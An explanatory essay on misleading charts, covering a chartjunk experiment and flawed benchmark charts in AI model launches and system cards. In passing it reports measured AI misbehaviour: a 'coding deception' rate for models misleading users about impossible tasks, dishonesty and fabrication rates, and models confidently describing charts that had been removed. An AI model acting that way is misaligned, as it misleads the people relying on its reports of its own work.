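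Bateman and colleagues tested 14 of Holmes's charts against plain versions with the same data. Each of 20 university students saw half the charts in each style and described them aloud; the first two charts were practice. The students described the subject, categories and trend about equally well in both styles. Ten students took a surprise memory test after five minutes, and their recall of these features didn't differ significantly between styles. The other ten took the test two to three weeks later and remembered all three features better for the decorated charts.

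This is some evidence against the idea that decoration always gets in the way, but with only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of accuracy. The students had unlimited time, and the experimenter prompted them when their answers were incomplete, which would help anyone the pictures had distracted. One person scored nearly all the answers. The statistical tests of memory were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for decoration. The result for trends (p = 0.042) would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, although the result for categories easily would be.

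The comparison also favours Holmes because his decorated charts all looked different, whereas the plain bar charts looked much alike, so distinctiveness may explain part of the benefit. Holmes's pictures fit their subjects unusually closely (the monster's teeth are the bars), so random clip art might not help at all. An earlier experiment that Bateman and colleagues cite found that background images made charts harder to interpret, but that axis lines, which Tufte might count as unnecessary ink, made people faster.

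Decoration can also convey an opinion. The students were more likely to see a value judgement in Holmes's charts than in the plain ones. A monster, for example, suggests that the spending is bad. Bateman and colleagues point out that a plain chart can be just as biased, through its title, scale or choice of data. They also cite Tractinsky and Meyer, who found that people added more chartjunk when they wanted to persuade or impress, particularly when the data reflected badly on them.

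## Charts in AI model launches and safety reports

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. One slide compared OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real problems in open-source software. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, or 52.8% without extended reasoning, and the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% and 30.8%. These numbers were correct, but FlowingData pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%.

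Changing the baseline cannot produce bars like these, because even a truncated axis gives the larger number the taller bar. The bars for 30.8% and 69.1% are the same height, so the lie factor between them is zero. Between 52.8% and 69.1% it is negative, because the bar gets shorter as the score rises. The slide made GPT-5 look far ahead of o3, when its lead was 5.8 percentage points.

### Wrong numbers and wrong labels

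A later slide in the same livestream had an accurate bar with a wrong number on it. It showed rates of "coding deception", or how often a model misled users about impossible coding tasks. The printed rates were 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's rate to 16.5%, which fits the bar shown on stage, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

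Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the charts a screwup and said the ones in the company's blog post were correct. The error on the deception slide makes his explanation more believable, because it made GPT-5 look worse than o3 on a measure where it was much better. PC Gamer also thought incompetence more likely than conspiracy, but complained that the original video was still on OpenAI's YouTube channel.

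A wrong label can reverse a chart's finding. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model), a chart labelled "Dishonesty rate" gives Mythos Preview the highest value, 80.0%. A reader suspected that the chart shows honesty instead, as its title and context suggest, and found what looked like the same mistake in a chart of hallucination rates two pages later. The reader is probably right, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 4.8 calls Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% dishonesty rate. Anthropic does log small corrections to these documents, and its changelog for the Opus 4.5 system card (Anthropic, 2025) includes a wrong figure number in a caption.

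Anthropic also replaced a chart on the day it launched Claude Sonnet 5, in June 2026. The chart plotted scores on BrowseComp, a web search test, against cost. Anthropic said the original data came from a simpler method than usual and understated Sonnet 5's performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to the pricier Opus* (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 was roughly level with the larger Opus 4.8 in the new chart.

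In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach objected that the old chart had disappeared and that the cost axis now ran to $50 instead of about $10. The longer axis may be reasonable, because the usual method allows the model up to 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process and customers pay for). But Schmalbach is right that publishing both charts with their data would have been better. Companies are probably quicker to spot an error that makes their product look bad than one that makes it look good, so outsiders need to be able to check the replacement.

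### Truncation near the ceiling

Truncating an axis is defensible when scores are close to 100%. A model that improves from 90% to 95% makes half as many errors, but on a full axis its bar grows by only 5.6%. Someone who has to repair every failure in 1,000 automated tasks would make 50 repairs instead of 100.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) makes the same kind of argument in words, describing GPT-5's 88% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing test, as "a one-third reduction in error rate" compared with o3. The table on the same page lists o3 at 79.6%, which implies a bigger reduction. Errors fell from 20.4% to 12%, or by 41%, while correct answers rose by 11%.

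This is a better argument for plotting error rates than for truncating the score axis. Bars for error rates of 20.4% and 12% can start at zero and show the improvement at its true size. On a truncated axis, the improvement's apparent size depends on where the designer starts the axis. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. On an axis that starts at 74%, GPT-5's bar would be 80% taller, a lie factor of 149, although its error rate is less than 2% lower.

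Error rates can mislead too, because they assume that a perfect score is possible. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommends that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions, OpenAI found. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark:

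0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.16

The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which cut the error rate by 24%. But if none of the flawed tasks could be passed fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the same rise would have removed roughly 70% of the avoidable errors. The meaning of a claim like "half the errors" therefore depends on whether the unsolved tasks can be passed fairly. Neither estimate of the reduction is reliable, because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training.

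### What a percentage point is worth

Even an accurately drawn chart of benchmark scores over time can give a false idea of progress, because most scores have no natural unit. A typical score is the percentage of tasks solved in a chosen set, so how much improvement a point represents depends on the tasks in that set. A different mix of tasks would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

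Suppose three models come out a year apart. The first can solve only easy tasks, the second can also solve medium ones, and the third can solve everything. Three benchmarks of 100 tasks each would tell different stories about them:

| Easy, medium and hard tasks | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 60% | 80% | 100% | Steady |
| 20, 20, 60 | 20% | 40% | 100% | Speeding up |
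| 20, 60, 20 | 20% | 80% | 100% | Slowing down |

All three benchmarks rank the models correctly, and all three charts could have full axes and a lie factor of 1. But the slope of each chart depends on the mix of tasks in its benchmark. A sudden jump could mean a model has become much better in general, or has learned one trick that solves 20 similar tasks. To find out which, readers have to look at the tasks it newly solved.

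Real models aren't this orderly, so the choice of tasks can affect rankings as well. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came fourth on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that the model lost that place about a week later, when the firm updated the index.

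Some measures have better units. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Hours have a true zero, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, so it makes sense to ask how fast the horizon is doubling. A slope in hours also describes something outside the test. The results still depend on the choice of tasks, though. METR's are mostly about software, and a model could have a much shorter horizon in other kinds of work. It is also debatable whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance as going from ten to twenty.

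### Omitted tasks and missing error bars

OpenAI corrected its chart of coding scores, but GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified remained in dispute. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) notes that all its runs used a fixed set of 477. PC Gamer reported that some observers wondered whether OpenAI had left out 23 inconvenient tasks to beat Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%.

The omitted tasks could have changed the order. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on all 500 would have been 71% if it had failed the other 23 and 76% if it had solved them. To beat 74.5%, it needed to solve 16 of the 23, a slightly lower success rate than it had on the 477. These figures therefore give no reason to think that the omission helped GPT-5.

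The other evidence also suggests that OpenAI didn't cherry-pick. OpenAI says that the reference solutions for the 23 tasks didn't reliably pass on its computers, and it lists all 23 tasks. Leaving out such tasks was fairly common, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch AI uses 484 in its own tests. Anthropic's later releases used all 500.

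The gap of 0.4 points was too small to matter anyway. It amounts to two tasks out of 500. If we treat the 477 tasks as a random sample of similar coding problems, the standard error of GPT-5's score is:

√(0.749 × 0.251 / 477) ≈ 0.02

The standard error is 2 percentage points, so a 95% interval would extend about 4 points either way. The difference between the two models is somewhat less uncertain than that because they attempted mostly the same tasks. Still, these scores don't show that GPT-5 was the better programmer.

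Error bars would have made this obvious. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on better AI testing, mentions complaints that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.1 also lacked error bars. But error bars show sampling error, not the uncertainty from the 23 missing tasks or from differences in how developers run the test. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, but didn't use the prompt for o3 because, it says, o3 didn't benefit.

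Critics of AI companies make the same mistake with small samples. In 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had gotten worse because its score on a test of fabricated answers had dropped from 87.6%. The old score came from six tasks and the new one from 30, BeInCrypto reported. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabrication.

### Choosing benchmarks and rivals

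A developer can run dozens of benchmarks and chart only the best results. Selection can matter a lot even within one benchmark, as it did in GPT-5's launch. τ²-bench tests whether a model can use tools to handle customer service, with separate tasks for telecoms, shops and airlines. OpenAI's announcement to developers promoted the telecoms result, where GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 scored 58.2%. It disclosed the other results in a table further down the page. GPT-5 was less than a point ahead of o3 on the shop tasks (81.1% against 80.2%) and behind it on the airline tasks (62.6% against 64.8%). Someone who read only the main text would greatly overestimate the improvement.

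*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the benchmarks that AI developers chose to mention when announcing new models. It covers 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025, whose announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks in all. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The paper argues that developers now use benchmarks in announcements less as standard measurements than to tell a story of progress.

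Their figures are good evidence that readers often can't compare models across companies, but weaker evidence of cherry-picking. A benchmark might have only one user because it is new or specialised, and the announcements don't show which tests a company ran and then left out. The 63.2% also counts each benchmark once, however often it appears. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, appear in many announcements, so the share of reported scores with no counterpart elsewhere must be smaller. Baack and colleagues excluded system cards, which usually report more tests than an announcement does.

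Developers also choose the conditions of a comparison. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives examples. OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, against 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But only GPT-4o had been told to reason step by step. Without that instruction it scored 87.2%, which shrinks the lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, although a newer version of GPT-4 did better than Claude on more than half the tests they shared. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare and exaggeration isn't necessarily deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a rival's model performs.

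Claims about cost depend just as much on the choice of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, says that on the coding benchmark CursorBench the model comes within 0.5% of the best score of the more expensive Claude Fable 5, at half the cost per task. On the broader Intelligence Index, the saving was about a quarter, at $2.03 per task against $2.75, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic's claim can therefore be accurate for CursorBench but a poor guide to what a customer will save. Opus 5 also cost more per task on the index than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which cost $1.80, though at two of its lower effort settings Opus 5 was both better and cheaper.

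A bar labeled with one model's name may include another model's answers. When safety filters block a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that independent testers therefore couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, and gives a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark. A footnote to the Opus 5 announcement discloses the same arrangement for one of its charts. If customers also get the fallback, the score describes the product fairly, though it describes the model named on the chart less accurately.

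Some companies publish unflattering comparisons. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, its launch page had a table of ten benchmarks with the best score in each row in bold. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led in five rows, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in two and Grok in three. The comparison wasn't perfect, since xAI ran Grok at a "high" effort setting and listed its rivals at "max", and nobody has checked all the rivals' scores against their sources. But readers could see from the page that Grok did not lead on most of the benchmarks.

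The exaggeration came afterwards. Musk wrote that Grok 4.6 was "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost", which depends entirely on how much weight each of the three gets. Then a post with 477,000 views announced that Grok had crushed GPT-5.6 Sol, and illustrated this with one of the three rows that Grok won. That row uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Grok's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 25 points:

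1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 0.54

So Grok should win about 54% of direct comparisons. Elo differences can be converted into expected win rates this way, but score differences on most benchmarks can't. Elo has no meaningful zero, so bars are a bad way to show it.

### Marketing pressure and AI as a chart reader

The EvalEval Coalition blames bad charts on the many purposes test results now serve. Companies use the same scores to advertise the product, persuade investors, help decide whether a model is ready for release and support claims that it is safe, and staff have to chart them in a hurry. The coalition lists four common faults: no indication of uncertainty, truncated axes, selective reporting and missing context.

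This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from people who work in the field, not from a study of how the charts were made. The list also leaves out the faults that made GPT-5's slides notorious, which were bars of the wrong height and a wrong number. Those are the easiest to prevent, because anyone can find them by comparing the bars with the labels. Missing tasks and unequal prompts are harder to detect, and readers usually learn about them only if the developer adds a footnote.

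AI models could do some of this checking. The reader who questioned the Mythos Preview charts also gave the system card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether its plots had any problems. It flagged the "Dishonesty rate" chart first. That is a single success, and false alarms could make such checks tedious. A model might also describe a chart it hasn't properly looked at. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.
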